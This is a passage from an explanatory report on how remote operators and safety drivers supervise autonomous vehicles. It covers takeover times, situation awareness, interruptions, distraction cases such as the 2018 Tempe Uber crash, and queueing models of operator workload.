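| 3 s | The driver checks a mirror | Gold and colleagues |
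| 9–12 s | Viewers stop improving much at counting and placing cars | Lu |
| More than 20 s | Viewers may still be improving at judging speeds | Lu |

#### Fast takeovers without understanding

The UK government study used two driving simulators, in which 97 people each completed eight motorway drives. After two to four minutes of automated driving, the car prompted them to take over, either because roadworks required a lower speed or because congestion had cleared and they could speed up. The researchers told them to take control as soon as they felt "ready and safe to do so".

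During most drives, participants had another task, such as reading a magazine or playing Tetris on a phone. Those using phones often started driving without putting the task aside, which shortened their takeover times. Judged by takeover time alone, these drivers would have seemed among the best prepared.

Participants rarely checked their mirrors after the request and looked mainly at the road and the speedometer. Some may have thought they did not need the mirrors because they only had to change speed. However, a driver who brakes for roadworks still needs to know what is behind them. The Department for Transport concludes that people may not have known where to find the information they needed.

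Some participants took longer than 10 seconds to take over, the time that United Nations rules allow with an automated lane-keeping system before the car begins to stop by itself. The exact times are hard to compare between the two simulators because participants at University College London took over by using the wheel or pedals, while those at Loughborough said "Ready to drive" and a researcher handed them control.

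### How much warning drivers need

Researchers can also vary the length of the warning to find the shortest one that lets drivers notice hazards as well as usual. *Minimum Time to Situation Awareness in Scenarios Involving Transfer of Control* (Samuel, Borowsky and colleagues, 2016) compared warnings of 4, 6, 8 and 12 seconds in a driving simulator. Before the warning, participants had spent more than a minute on another task without looking at the road. They needed at least 8 seconds of warning to detect a possible pedestrian hazard as accurately as people who had been driving all along.

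A later University of Massachusetts Amherst study, *Minimum Time to Situational Awareness During Transfer of Control* (Knodler, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2020), seems to contradict this. Twenty-one young drivers received a 6-second warning before hazards such as a hidden pedestrian or a car pulling out. They noticed 92% to 96% of the hazards, whether or not they had been doing something else, and Knodler and colleagues concluded that 6 seconds was enough.

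Their warning, however, included a picture of the hazard, so drivers knew what to look for and had less to work out for themselves. The researchers acknowledge that the result may not hold with a less specific alert. They also counted a hazard as noticed if the driver glanced at it, but a glance does not show that the driver knew what the hazard would do next. Each percentage is based on at most 42 drives, too few to detect a small effect of the other tasks.

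Knodler and colleagues had also planned to report takeover times, based on when drivers switched off the automation. They discarded these times because two people timing the same videos disagreed too much, although the pair agreed almost perfectly on how long drivers had looked away from the road. Observers would probably also disagree about when an operator understood the situation on a street.

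### What changes when the operator is somewhere else

The setup in Delft was closer to a remote operator's than to a driver's. Participants sat in front of a monitor, could not turn their heads to see more, felt no movement and heard only a standard motorway sound unrelated to the cars. Their times may therefore apply better to remote operators than to the drivers Lu had in mind.

*Situation Awareness in Remote Operators of Autonomous Vehicles* (Mutzenich, Durant and colleagues, 2021) examines what people notice through a video link. Ten people watched eight videos of driving on four types of road. When each video stopped, they described what they had seen, what was happening and what might happen next. Free descriptions can reveal details that a researcher would not have thought to ask about, and the team used them to draw up categories for assessing remote operators. The method shows what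 people understand but does not measure how long they take to understand it.

A remote operator can't feel the vehicle brake, tilt or hit a kerb, as a person inside would. On video, a robot with a wheel caught on a kerb can look the same as one waiting for a pedestrian. To find out which it is, the operator may have to check the motor readings or tell the robot to move a few centimetres, and both take time. A microphone could restore some of the missing information. *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* cites an experiment in which sound significantly improved people's awareness in simulated accidents.

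A driver who glances over a shoulder knows which direction they are looking in, but an operator with four separate, narrow camera views has to work out how they fit together and whether a cyclist leaving one view is the same cyclist entering the next. This is harder with drones because hazards can also come from above and below.

**Video delay.** With a video delay of 0.3 seconds, a vehicle moving at 10 metres per second is 3 metres ahead of where it appears on screen. This makes remote driving difficult but hardly affects the time needed to understand a stopped vehicle's situation, because 0.3 seconds is small compared with 20 seconds of looking and thinking. A frozen picture is more dangerous, because the operator may mistake it for live video of a quiet street.

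The cause of a stop may be out of sight by the time the operator looks. If a dog made the robot stop and then ran off, the operator sees an empty pavement. Replaying the previous ten seconds at double speed would take five seconds and might explain the stop. The Delft experiment gives indirect support for such a replay, because people understood the same final scene better when their clip had started earlier. But they also had more time to look, so it is unclear from this experiment how much of the benefit came from seeing earlier events.

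### Awareness ratings with a vibrating vest

The same study of hazard monitoring (October 2026) tested whether touch could make up for some of what video lacks. Eighteen people monitored a simulated car and a simulated drone while up to three other vehicles converged on it from about 50 metres away at 15 metres per second. They used four camera views, a vest that vibrated to indicate the direction of each hazard, or both. The screens were off when they used only the vest.

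Participants then rated ten aspects of the situation and of their own attention and understanding. The researchers combined the ratings into an overall awareness score.

| Vehicle | Video only | Vest only | Video and vest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 21.3 | 23.7 | 25.5 |
| Drone | 16.0 | 21.5 | 21.5 |

Both setups with the vest scored significantly higher than video alone, and neither significantly changed workload. The paper's text gives 23.7 for the car with video and vest, but the separate ratings sum to about 25.4, so the figure in the table is probably right.

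The scores for the vest alone are hard to accept as evidence of better awareness. People with no video rated their awareness higher than people watching four cameras. The simulation always detected the hazards and activated the right part of the vest, so people without video knew which direction the hazards came from, but they could not have known what the hazards looked like or whether there was room to avoid them. On ratings of understanding, the vest with video was significantly better than video alone, but the vest without video was not.

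The formula also adds points for concentration and arousal, so someone who tries harder can get a higher awareness score without knowing more. An earlier comparison cited in the paper found that such ratings were more closely associated with confidence, while the freeze-and-ask test measured accurate knowledge.

For more direct evidence, the researchers had participants press a key when they were ready, then report the number, positions and order of the hazards. The paper does not report how accurate these answers were or how long people took to press the key. It therefore supports the claim that people felt better informed with a vest, but not that they understood sooner.

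### Choosing and sending a command

The ways of sending a command differ in how soon the operator sends the first instruction and how long the operator must then attend to the vehicle. The next table uses invented times for getting a robot past 40 metres of roadworks. In each case, the operator needs 20 seconds to understand the situation, and the robot can then run alone for 600 seconds.

| Method | Command time | Further control | Interaction time | Simple fan-out |
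|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose a suggested detour | 4 s | None | 24 s | 26 |
| Draw a path | 12 s | None | 32 s | About 20 |
| Drive remotely | 2 s | 40 s | 62 s | About 11 |

Remote driving has the shortest command time, because the operator can start moving the robot before planning the whole route. But it also has the lowest fan-out, because the operator cannot leave until the robot is past the roadworks. A company that measured only total response latency would prefer the method that occupies its operators the longest.

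**Suggested options** save time only if one of them is right. If the software is wrong about what is happening in the street, all its suggestions may be wrong too, and the operator has to read and reject them before using another method. Suggestions also let the operator answer without understanding the situation. Short command times may then be a warning sign, as they were for the drivers who kept using their phones.

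**Drawing a path** takes longer through a narrow gap. Accot and Zhai described the relationship in 1997 in what became known as the steering law:

**drawing time = a + b × (length ÷ width)**

The constants a and b depend on the person and the device. A robot 0.6 metres wide in a lane 1.2 metres wide has 0.6 metres to spare, so if the lane is 12 metres long, the ratio of length to spare width is 20. A robot 0.9 metres wide would have only 0.3 metres to spare, which doubles the ratio to 40 and doubles the part of the drawing time that depends on it. Zooming in does not change the ratio, because it enlarges the length and the gap by the same factor. Software that keeps the path clear of obstacles could save more time, since the operator would then need to mark only a few points.

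A slow link impairs **remote driving** most. In experiments with remote-controlled manipulators in the 1960s, people coped with a delayed picture by moving a little, waiting for the result and moving again. If an operator pauses 20 times, each for a half-second round trip, a drive that would otherwise take 40 seconds takes 50.

### Displays that shorten the response

Adding vibration or sound to an alert speeds up the response slightly. In one experiment in Liang and colleagues' review, drivers who had been watching a video took over after an average of 2.42 seconds with a visual alert and 1.88 seconds when the seat or another surface also vibrated. Half a second can prevent a collision, but it is small compared with the ten seconds or more that people may need to understand the traffic. The vibration probably made drivers look up or reach for the wheel sooner, which shortens appraisal or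 movement but not the time needed to understand the traffic.

Alerts that describe the problem are more promising. The high detection rates in the 6-second study suggest that a picture of the hazard helps people find it quickly, although the study did not test the alert without the picture. The Department for Transport also recommends that cars give the specific reason for a takeover request. For the delivery robot, a useful alert might show the planned route, mark where the software classified it as blocked and replay the last few seconds.

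Lu tested a way to start building drivers' awareness before they need to take over. In a simulator experiment with 41 drivers, 12 seconds before reaching a zebra crossing, the car issued a request to monitor the road. If pedestrians then crossed, 5 seconds before a potential collision, it issued a request to take over. Drivers looked at the road after the monitoring request. They handled the takeover better than when they received only the takeover request, and they reported a lower workload and more trust in the system.

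A robot approaching roadworks could likewise ask its operator to look. The operator would then begin to understand the situation before the robot stopped, which would shorten the total response latency. But many early requests would be unnecessary. If one in five led to a real problem and the operator looked for 20 seconds each time, operators would look for 100 seconds for each real problem, to save at most 20 seconds of delay. That may be worthwhile for a robotaxi approaching a railway crossing, but probably not for a parcel robot on a quiet pavement.

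A display that emphasises one hazard can also draw attention away from others. In Lu's one-second clips, people who saw the stopped car ahead looked less at the rear-view mirror and knew less about the traffic behind. This effect disappeared with longer clips. An operator in a hurry might study the highlighted barrier and miss the lorry reversing beside it.

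## Time lost to interruptions, task switching and distraction

While an operator works on one vehicle's problem, something else usually competes for their attention, such as an alert from another vehicle, a passenger's call or a phone notification. An interruption delays both the vehicle they were helping and the next one that needs them, and the delay can last longer than the interruption.

### One interruption, from alert to resumption

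*Interrupted by my car?* (Janssen, Iqbal and colleagues) divides a driver's takeover from an automated car into ten stages, ending when the driver resumes what they were doing before. A similar sequence applies to the operator who is guiding one robot across a car park when another stops at the roadworks.

When the alert arrives, the operator glances at it to judge how urgent it is, and may look back and forth between the two tasks for a while. When the robot in the car park reaches a clear stretch, the operator makes a mental note of what the robot still has to do and turns to the roadworks. After sending the detour, they return to the car park, recall their plan or work it out again, and carry on.

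Psychologists call the time between the alert and the start of the new task the interruption lag. The resumption lag runs from the end of the new task to the first action on the old one. Under the counting rule, both can add distraction time, the interruption lag for the robot at the roadworks and the resumption lag for the robot in the car park. A company that timed only the vehicle that sent the alert would miss the resumption lag.

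Janssen and colleagues use an invented example to explain why the stopping point matters. A driver is writing an email when the car warns of roadworks. With 30 seconds' notice, the driver checks the road, finishes the last two sentences and takes over calmly. With 10 seconds' notice, the driver drops the tablet, overlooks a lane merge and nearly crashes, and later has to reread the whole email.

People who wait for a stopping point risk forgetting what they put off. Cummings and colleagues describe a case from October 1998 in which two Boeing 737s were on course to cross paths over Australia at the same altitude. A controller and a supervisor spotted the conflict 90 minutes ahead and marked it for later action. Traffic then increased, a third controller joined them, and all three overlooked the conflict until one of the crews raised it at the last minute.

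### The cost of changing task

Switching takes time even when people have nothing to remember from the previous task. Rogers and Monsell showed this in *Costs of a Predictable Switch Between Simple Cognitive Tasks* (1995). Participants saw a letter and a digit together and classified either the digit as odd or even, or the letter as a vowel or consonant. In most of the experiments the task changed every second trial, so people always knew which one was next, but they were still slower on the first trial after each change.

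This switch cost fell as the time to prepare increased to 0.6 seconds. Much of it remained even with 1.2 seconds, but only on the first trial of the new task. Rogers and Monsell concluded that people can partly adjust to a task in advance, but can finish adjusting only once they see something to perform it on.

In data from Logan and Bundesen, which *How the Working Memory with Distributed Executive Control Model* reproduces, switching tasks slowed responses by 331 milliseconds when people had no time to prepare and by 167 milliseconds when they had 900 milliseconds. In *Preparatory Switches of Auditory Spatial and Non-Spatial Attention Among Simultaneous Voices*, preparation reduced the response delay from switching attention between voices by 40%.

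Switch cost is the difference in response time between switching tasks and repeating one, so it can shrink without people switching any faster. In *Stimulus-level interference disrupts repetition benefit during task switching in middle childhood*, the cost for adults fell from 187 to 128 milliseconds as the interval between trials grew. Much of that fall came from slower responses when they repeated a task after a long interval. *Advance Preparation in Task Switching* questions whether people use the interval for switching at all. On this view, they use it to call up the next task, whether or not the task has changed.

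Monsell's review *Task switching* (2003) attributes the delay in switching tasks partly to the time needed to set up the new task and partly to lingering effects of the previous one. Training reduced this delay considerably, to about 20 milliseconds, but did not eliminate it (Berryhill and Hughes, 2009).

These delays are small for an operator. Someone who switched tasks ten times in a minute, at a third of a second each, would lose about 3 seconds. But participants in these experiments finished each trial before the next one began, whereas an operator often leaves a problem half solved.

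### Getting back to a half-finished problem

Altmann and Trafton (2002), in *Memory for Goals*, treat an interrupted intention as a memory that competes with others. Each memory has a level of activation, which rises with use and fades with time. To resume a task, people have to retrieve the right intention while more recent ones are still active. In its simplest form, the activation is:

**activation = ln(n ÷ √T)**

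Here n is how many times the person has thought of the intention, and T is how long ago they formed it. Suppose an operator thinks of the plan for the car park four times in the 4 seconds before turning away. The activation is ln(4 ÷ 2), or about 0.7. A minute later, if the operator hasn't thought of the plan again, it is ln(4 ÷ 8), or about −0.7. To keep it at 0.7 after 64 seconds, the operator would have had to think of the plan 16 times in total. In general, keeping an intention equally active for four times as long takes twice as many rehearsals, which is hard to manage while solving another problem.

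Cues can also help the operator retrieve the plan. A cue is something on the screen, such as a half-drawn path, that the operator associated with the plan before leaving. Seeing it can raise the plan's activation enough for them to retrieve it. The interruption lag is valuable because it gives the operator a chance to rehearse the plan and link it to what is on the screen.

In *Preparing to Resume an Interrupted Task*, Trafton, Altmann and colleagues (2003) tested whether a warning before an interruption helps people resume their task faster. Some participants had 8 seconds' warning before each interruption and others had none. Those with a warning spent more of their time preparing to resume, and resumed faster. The others partly caught up with practice, so people can apparently learn to cope with abrupt interruptions.

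The resumption lag in laboratory tasks is usually a few seconds, but the errors that follow an interruption may matter more than the delay. In *Momentary Interruptions Can Derail the Train of Thought*, Altmann, Trafton and Hambrick (2014) had people repeat a fixed sequence of steps. Interruptions averaging 2.8 seconds doubled the rate at which people lost their place, and those averaging 4.4 seconds tripled it. Response times increased less. An operator who looks away at an alert for three seconds may therefore resume with little apparent delay but skip a step, such as checking on a reversing lorry.

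People take far longer to return to an interrupted task when they are free to do other things first. *Disruption and Recovery of Computing Tasks* (Iqbal and Horvitz, 2007) logged the computer use of 27 office workers for two weeks. After responding to an alert, they spent about 10 minutes on other things and then needed another 10 to 15 minutes to get back to focused work. Remembering can account for little of this time. The alert gave people an occasion to check other messages and open other programs. Operators with a stopped robot on the screen have a stronger reason to go back, but those who were only watching the fleet when interrupted may get sidetracked in the same way.

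### Switching between robots

Goodrich, Quigley and Cosenzo (2005), in *Task Switching and Multi-Robot Teams*, added the cost of switching to the calculation of how many robots one person can manage. They inferred it from how well people spotted changes in a scene after working on something else. If each visit to a vehicle begins with a switching time SC, simple fan-out becomes:

**fan-out = NT ÷ (IT + SC) + 1**

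For a vehicle that runs alone for 600 seconds and then needs 80 seconds of help, a switching time of 10 seconds lowers fan-out from 8.5 to about 7.7. An engineer should add switching time only if the interaction time leaves out reorientation. If timing started when the operator selected the vehicle, the interaction time already includes those seconds.

Operators may also have to switch between goals for the robots. In *Human Control of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles* (2006), Squire, Trafton and Parasuraman had people command a team of simulated robots in a game of capture the flag. People took longer when they had to switch between attack and defence, and the delay depended on the type of controls they had. An operator who moves from rescuing a delivery robot to planning a drone's search pattern makes a similar switch.

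Tests of systems that choose which robot an operator should help have been disappointing. *Task switching and single vs multiple alarms* reports two experiments in which people searched for victims with a team of robots and restored any that failed. In the first, some people saw all the alarms at once, others saw only the oldest, and a third group had no alarms. All the failures were equally difficult, so the order of repair should not have mattered, and showing one alarm at a time should have saved people the effort of choosing. In the second, the failures differed in difficulty, and one version showed the quickest repair first. In both experiments, people directed by the system did worse than predicted.

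In *Task Switching and Cognitively Compatible guidance for Control of Multiple Robots*, Lewis, Chien and colleagues reanalysed experiments in which guidance towards a demonstrably better choice of robot also failed to improve performance. They had earlier suggested that people lose some advantage when they don't switch by choice. People who choose for themselves can wait until they finish a step, or pick a robot near the one they have just helped. This explanation is plausible, but these comparisons don't separate it from other reasons people might follow guidance badly.

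### Secondary tasks and takeover time

Drivers who do something else while the car drives usually take over later. In Eriksson and Stanton's simulator study, the median takeover time was about 4.6 seconds for drivers who only monitored the car and 6.1 seconds for those reading a magazine. The readers' times also varied more. In the meta-analysis by Zhang and colleagues, takeover times were longer when people held a device or did a visual task.

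How much a secondary task delays takeover depends on the kind of task. Pandey's doctoral thesis, *Buzz Buzz* (2021), cites an experiment by Gold and colleagues in which a spoken task had no effect on takeover time and only minor effects on how well people drove afterwards. Heavier traffic did slow takeover. People can talk with their eyes on the road and their hands free, so this result is weak evidence about the effects of using a phone.

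Greater variation in takeover times can make more drivers late than a slower average does. Suppose drivers have 8 seconds to take over, and their takeover times are normally distributed with a mean of 5 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.5. About 2% will be too late. If a secondary task raises the mean to 6 seconds without changing the standard deviation, 9% will be too late. If it also doubles the standard deviation to 3 seconds, 25% will be too late. These numbers are invented, and real takeover times have a longer tail of slow responses than a normal distribution, so a company would need to measure the tail directly.

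#### The same question in a control room

In *Human-Centered Design and Evaluation of a Workplace for the Remote Assistance*, a secondary task did not slow people's first reaction, which appears to contradict the driving results. Schrank and colleagues had 34 people with engineering qualifications remotely assist a simulated shuttle bus. They confirmed that a puddle was safe to drive through, set waypoints around a parked vehicle, or chose a new route past a closed road. Meanwhile, they heard a digit every five seconds and said whether it matched the previous one (the easier task) or the one before that (the harder task). The table averages the three situations.

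| Measure | No secondary task | Easier task | Harder task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to accept the request | 7.0 s | 6.2 s | 6.1 s |
| Time from acceptance to completion | 43.5 s | 40.6 s | 47.4 s |
| Self-rated situation awareness (−5 to 13) | 7.6 | 7.1 | 6.0 |
| Workload rating (1 to 21) | 6.5 | 8.7 | 10.3 |

Completion times differed significantly only between the easier and harder secondary tasks, by 6.8 seconds. Neither time differed significantly from the time with no secondary task. Subtracting the undisturbed total, as the counting rule requires, gives a distraction time of 3.0 seconds for the harder task and −3.6 seconds for the easier one.

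The negative figure probably reflects practice. Everyone did the trials without a secondary task first, so they knew the screens better by the time the digits were added. The time lost to both tasks could therefore be greater than the subtraction indicates.

The experiment made it easy to react promptly. The digits were spoken, which left people's eyes free for the screen where requests appeared. Each request followed 25 seconds of automated driving, so people could learn when to expect it. They also had no tasks on other vehicles. Schrank and colleagues explain the result by saying that accepting a request is the same simple action every time and needs little thought, whereas solving the problem draws on the same mental resources as remembering digits. Their explanation fits the data, but an operator absorbed in a second video feed could easily miss a request that these participants saw.

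### When one problem holds all the attention

People sometimes stay with one problem long after they should have looked elsewhere. Researchers call this attentional fixation or tunnelling. In a simulator, for example, operators perfected their schedule while their aircraft flew into danger.

In December 1972, the crew of Eastern Air Lines Flight 401 were approaching Miami when the light that should have confirmed the nose wheel was down did not come on. They set the autopilot to hold their height and tried to find out whether the wheel or the bulb was at fault. The plane began to descend gently, and nobody noticed. A warning chime sounded after it left its assigned height, but no one in the cockpit reacted. The plane crashed in the Everglades, killing 101 people.

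During the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the operators faced hundreds of alarms. Cummings and colleagues describe how a relief valve stuck open with no indication in the control room, and the reactor lost coolant. The operators concentrated on several wrong explanations and ignored some of the information that contradicted them.

Fixation differs from ordinary distraction because the person is working hard on something that matters, so measuring effort or time spent on the task would not reveal it. Software could suggest checking the other vehicles when an operator has spent longer on one vehicle than such problems usually take, but it would sometimes interrupt an operator who had a good reason to stay.

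### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with a safety driver behind the wheel to watch the road and intervene. The table follows the reconstruction in the NTSB's 2019 report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*.

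| Time relative to impact | The car | The safety driver |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s before | Detects an object, which is the pedestrian | Looking down |
| 1.2 s before | Classes the situation as hazardous and starts a one-second pause | Looking down |
| About 1 s before | Still in the pause | Looks up at the road |
| 0.2 s before | Sounds an alert and begins to slow down | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 s before | Travelling at 39 mph | Takes the steering wheel |
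| 0.7 s after | – | Brakes |

The software never identified Herzberg as a pedestrian. It changed its classification several times between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object, and each time it discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. Uber had built in the one-second pause to keep the car from braking for false alarms.

The safety driver had been looking down for about five seconds before she looked up. She had spent about a third of the trip looking away from the road, towards a phone that was streaming a television programme. She was looking down for about 4.6 of the 6.3 seconds between the car's first detection and her braking. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. The car's only alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, so she could not have relied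 on it to return her attention to the road in time.

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the driver's failure to monitor the road because she was distracted by her phone. It also listed several contributing factors, without dividing responsibility into percentages. Uber assessed safety risks inadequately, oversaw its drivers ineffectively and lacked measures against their complacency, all of which the NTSB traced to an inadequate safety culture. The other factors were that Herzberg crossed outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and that Arizona did not oversee testing sufficiently.

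Uber had a camera pointed at its drivers but rarely reviewed the recordings. It had also reduced the crew of each car from two people to one a few months earlier, which removed the colleague who might have noticed that the driver was on her phone. In 2019, prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation.

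Remote supervisors can also be distracted by their phones. Schrank and colleagues cite the 2016 rail crash at Bad Aibling, Germany, in which two trains collided on a single-track line and twelve people died. The train controller had been playing a game on his phone.

### Too little work and too much

Supervising an autonomous vehicle itself encourages distraction, so operators' phone use is not only a matter of discipline. Pandey cites a literature review that attributes drivers' non-driving activities under automation to monotony, boredom and the passive nature of supervising. Janssen and colleagues cite a review that found that as automation increases, drivers distract themselves more, know less about the traffic around them and respond later to critical events.

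In *Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control* (Cummings, Mastracchio and colleagues, 2013), participants supervised several simulated uncrewed vehicles for four hours, and the system needed their input only every 10, 20 or 30 minutes. On average, they were distracted for almost half the time. The best performer paid attention for most of the session, but the runner-up scored only 1% lower despite being distracted for almost a third of it. He checked the vehicles at regular intervals and did other things in between.

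Regular checks work if problems can wait until the next check. In Tempe, looking away for five seconds was too long, but an operator supervising delivery robots that stop safely when uncertain could look away for much longer without harm.

A manager might add vehicles to prevent boredom, but a fleet large enough to keep an operator alert on a quiet day can leave them unable to respond when problems increase. If each vehicle needs one minute of help every two hours, an operator is busy 8% of the time with ten vehicles and 50% of the time with sixty, which is a comfortable workload on an average day. If heavy rain tripled the number of problems, the operator with sixty vehicles would have 90 minutes of work to do every hour.

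Operators could do other work in the quiet periods instead, if they can drop it at once. Schrank and colleagues doubt that companies should give remote operators extra tasks. They favour a separate role for talking to passengers, because passengers are most likely to call when their vehicle is in trouble and the operator is busiest.

### Timing, warnings and reminders

Daniel McFarlane distinguished four ways for software to time an interruption. It can interrupt immediately, announce the matter and let the person decide when to deal with it (negotiated), estimate when the person is free (mediated), or interrupt at fixed times (scheduled). Cummings and colleagues report that people generally perform best with negotiated interruptions. Immediate interruptions get a prompt response but lead to more mistakes, so they are worth using when a vehicle is blocking a railway crossing but not when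 its battery is low. A negotiated alert also needs a reminder, or the operator may forget it, as happened with the conflict over Australia.

Even an alert that people decide to ignore takes some of their attention. Cummings and colleagues cite an experiment in which merely reconsidering whether to switch tasks made people slower and less accurate, and others in which scrolling text in a chat window distracted people. Removing scrolling text from an operator's screen and holding routine messages until the current vehicle is running again would help.

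An advance warning gives people time to reach a stopping point and rehearse what they will have to remember, as the 8-second warning did in Trafton and colleagues' experiment. Cummings and colleagues cite research in which adding cues during the warning did not shorten recovery, and one study in which the cues seemed to lengthen it. A warning also helps only when the software can predict the interruption, as it can with roadworks on a planned route. It can seldom predict that a dog will run into the road.

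Another approach is to keep people informed without interrupting them. Pandey had people in a driving simulator play the phone game Fruit Ninja while the car drove itself. Some wore a device that vibrated in different patterns to describe the road and traffic. They answered more questions about the situation correctly than people without it, looked up less often, and played the game about equally well. But the device had patterns for only five kinds of situation, and looking up less often would be a disadvantage whenever something else went wrong.

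The most useful aid for operators returning from an interruption may be a list of what they missed. St. John and colleagues (2005) gave people monitoring a changing display a table that logged each change during an interruption. The table appeared to help them recover better than a replay of the raw video did. For the robot in the car park, the list might be "van left, two pedestrians behind, path still clear", which takes a second or two to read. But the software has to recognise which changes matter, and an operator who trusts the list will not look for a change it left out.

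## Waiting while the operator helps another vehicle

If operators finish with one vehicle before turning to the next, the other vehicles have to queue, and queueing theory can estimate how long they wait. Mobility Engineering Tech's *Queuing Model for Supervisory Control of Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles* treats tasks as customers, and the operator and the software as servers. In its example simulation, one person defends an oil platform with uncrewed aircraft, boats and submarines. An unknown ship can add four tasks to the queue, one after another: sending a boat, identifying the ship from a picture, sending a submarine and ordering the attack.

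### Why waits grow faster than the workload

Service time is how long the operator spends on one vehicle, including any remote driving after the first command. Utilisation (ρ) is the number of requests per second multiplied by the mean service time (S). The coefficient of variation (CV) is the standard deviation of service times divided by their mean. If requests arrive at random and the operator takes them in order, then:

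**mean wait = ρ ÷ (1 − ρ) × (1 + CV²) ÷ 2 × S**

A vehicle that asks for help finds the operator busy with probability ρ. The job in progress then has an average of (1 + CV²) ÷ 2 × S left to run. That is half of S if all jobs take equally long, and more if they vary, because a request is more likely to arrive during a long job than a short one. The vehicles already in the queue add ρ times the mean wait. Multiplying the average remaining job time by ρ, adding the delay from the queue and solving for the mean wait gives the formula.

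In the next table, each vehicle needs help once every two hours, S is 60 seconds and CV is 1. The last column also assumes an exponential distribution, in which most jobs are short and a few are very long.

| Vehicles | Utilisation | Mean wait | Vehicles waiting over 5 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 50% | 60 s | 4% |
| 84 | 70% | 140 s | 16% |
| 108 | 90% | 540 s | 55% |

The first 24 extra vehicles add 80 seconds to the mean wait, and the next 24 add 400 seconds. Varied service times also lengthen the wait, even when the average job length stays the same. At 70% utilisation with jobs averaging one minute, the mean wait is 70 seconds if every job takes exactly a minute and 350 seconds if the coefficient of variation is 2.

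The formula measures time from the vehicle's request for help, so its result is a few seconds longer than the queue wait under the counting rule.

### The 70% ceiling

Designers often try to keep operators busy no more than 70% of the time, a limit that Cummings and Mitchell support with several earlier studies. Some limit is necessary because a fleet as large as simple fan-out allows would keep the operator busy 100% of the time, and the formula then gives an infinite wait.

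In the example, the mean wait rises smoothly with utilisation, from 111 seconds at 65% to 140 at 70% and 180 at 75%. These figures assume that the operator works equally well at any load. A study that finds worse mission performance above 70% may therefore have measured the effect of longer waits rather than operator overload.

Some evidence suggests that people also respond more slowly when they are busy. Donmez, Nehme and Cummings, in *Modeling Workload Impact in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control*, compared a simulation with an experiment in which 74 people supervised uncrewed vehicles of different types. Vehicles waited longer for the operator's attention when utilisation was high, and the simulation matched the data better once it included this relationship. Cummings and Nehme (2010), in *Modeling the impact of workload in network centric supervisory control settings*, added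 a delay to each interaction that depended on utilisation. Without this delay, their simulation overestimated performance with four, six and eight vehicles and underestimated it with two. They modelled the delay as a parabolic function of utilisation, which changes gradually and has no threshold at 70% or any other level.

Operators also partly determine their own measured utilisation. In Hart (2010), *Assessing the impact of low workload in supervisory control*, operators with different light workloads tended to be busy for about the same share of the time, so some of them must have found extra things to do. Average utilisation also does not show how work and rest alternate. *Workload Modeling using Time Windows and Utilization*, by Lee, Kolling and Lewis, treats the spacing of breaks as a separate influence on air traffic controllers' errors.

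The ceiling is a reasonable starting point if vehicles can safely wait a couple of minutes, but it is far too high for requests that cannot wait at all. It leaves the operator time to scan the fleet, which click and command logs do not record as busy time.

### Sharing a queue

Two operators with separate fleets, each busy 70% of the time, leave vehicles waiting 140 seconds on average. If they take requests from a single queue, the mean wait falls to about 58 seconds, although each does as much work as before. With exponential service times, the formula for two operators is:

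**mean wait = ρ² ÷ (1 − ρ²) × S**

Sharing helps because, with separate fleets, one operator can sit idle while a vehicle waits for the other.

The benefit depends on both operators helping any vehicle equally fast. If unfamiliar streets add 10 seconds to every job, S rises to 70 seconds, utilisation rises to about 82%, and the mean wait returns to 140 seconds. A compromise is to give each operator a regular group of vehicles and let a colleague help one of them only if it would otherwise wait a long time.

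Handing over a half-solved problem is riskier, because the second operator has to work out what the first already knew. Chandarana, Shyr and Tyson, in *Predictive Model for Workload in Remote Operators During sUAS Contingency Scenarios*, propose that software detect when an operator is overloaded and suggest temporarily handing some drones to colleagues. They did not test handovers, but they built a model that used measurements such as the time until an operator's first new route to predict whether the operator would rate the workload above or below the median. It was right about 64% to 76% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. At that accuracy, software would often suggest that an operator who was coping well hand over some drones.

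### Many requests at once

The queueing formula assumes that vehicles run into trouble independently, but one event can stop many of them. Chandarana and colleagues simulated this with pilots who each supervised 12 delivery drones. A temporary no-fly zone blocked the routes of two or four drones at once, and the pilot had to reroute them all.

If ten vehicles ask for help together and each needs 60 seconds, the first is served immediately, the second waits 60 seconds and the tenth waits 540. The average is 270 seconds. In general, for n requests:

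**mean wait = (n − 1) ÷ 2 × S**

The ten vehicles would wait just as long for an operator who is busy 10% of the day, so average utilisation does not predict this delay. A second operator would cut the mean wait to 120 seconds, but would have little to do on most days. A company therefore needs staff it can call on quickly, or vehicles that can wait safely, for events such as the San Francisco power cut.

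### Choosing which vehicle to help first

When several vehicles are waiting, the order in which the operator helps them affects the mean wait. If five of the ten problems take 20 seconds each and five take 100, the mean wait is 170 seconds when the operator handles the short problems first and 370 seconds when the long ones come first.

The operator can choose which vehicle to help first by dividing the harm from each second of waiting by the expected service time and picking the highest result. This rule is better than starting with the shortest job, which can be a mistake if a longer one is dangerous. Suppose a robot on a tram line causes ten units of harm per second and needs 120 seconds of help, while one on a quiet pavement causes one unit per second and needs 20 seconds. Their scores are 0.083 and 0.05, so the operator helps the robot on the tram line first. The robot on the pavement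 then waits 120 seconds and causes 120 units of harm in that time. In the opposite order, the robot on the tram line would wait 20 seconds and cause 200 units.

Giving urgent requests priority shifts waiting to the other requests without reducing the total. In the 70% example, if 20% of requests are urgent and the operator finishes the current job before taking one, the mean wait for urgent requests falls from 140 seconds to 49, while the mean for the rest rises to 163. If half of all requests count as urgent, the urgent ones wait 65 seconds on average. To shorten urgent waits much further, the operator has to leave jobs partway through and risk losing their place.

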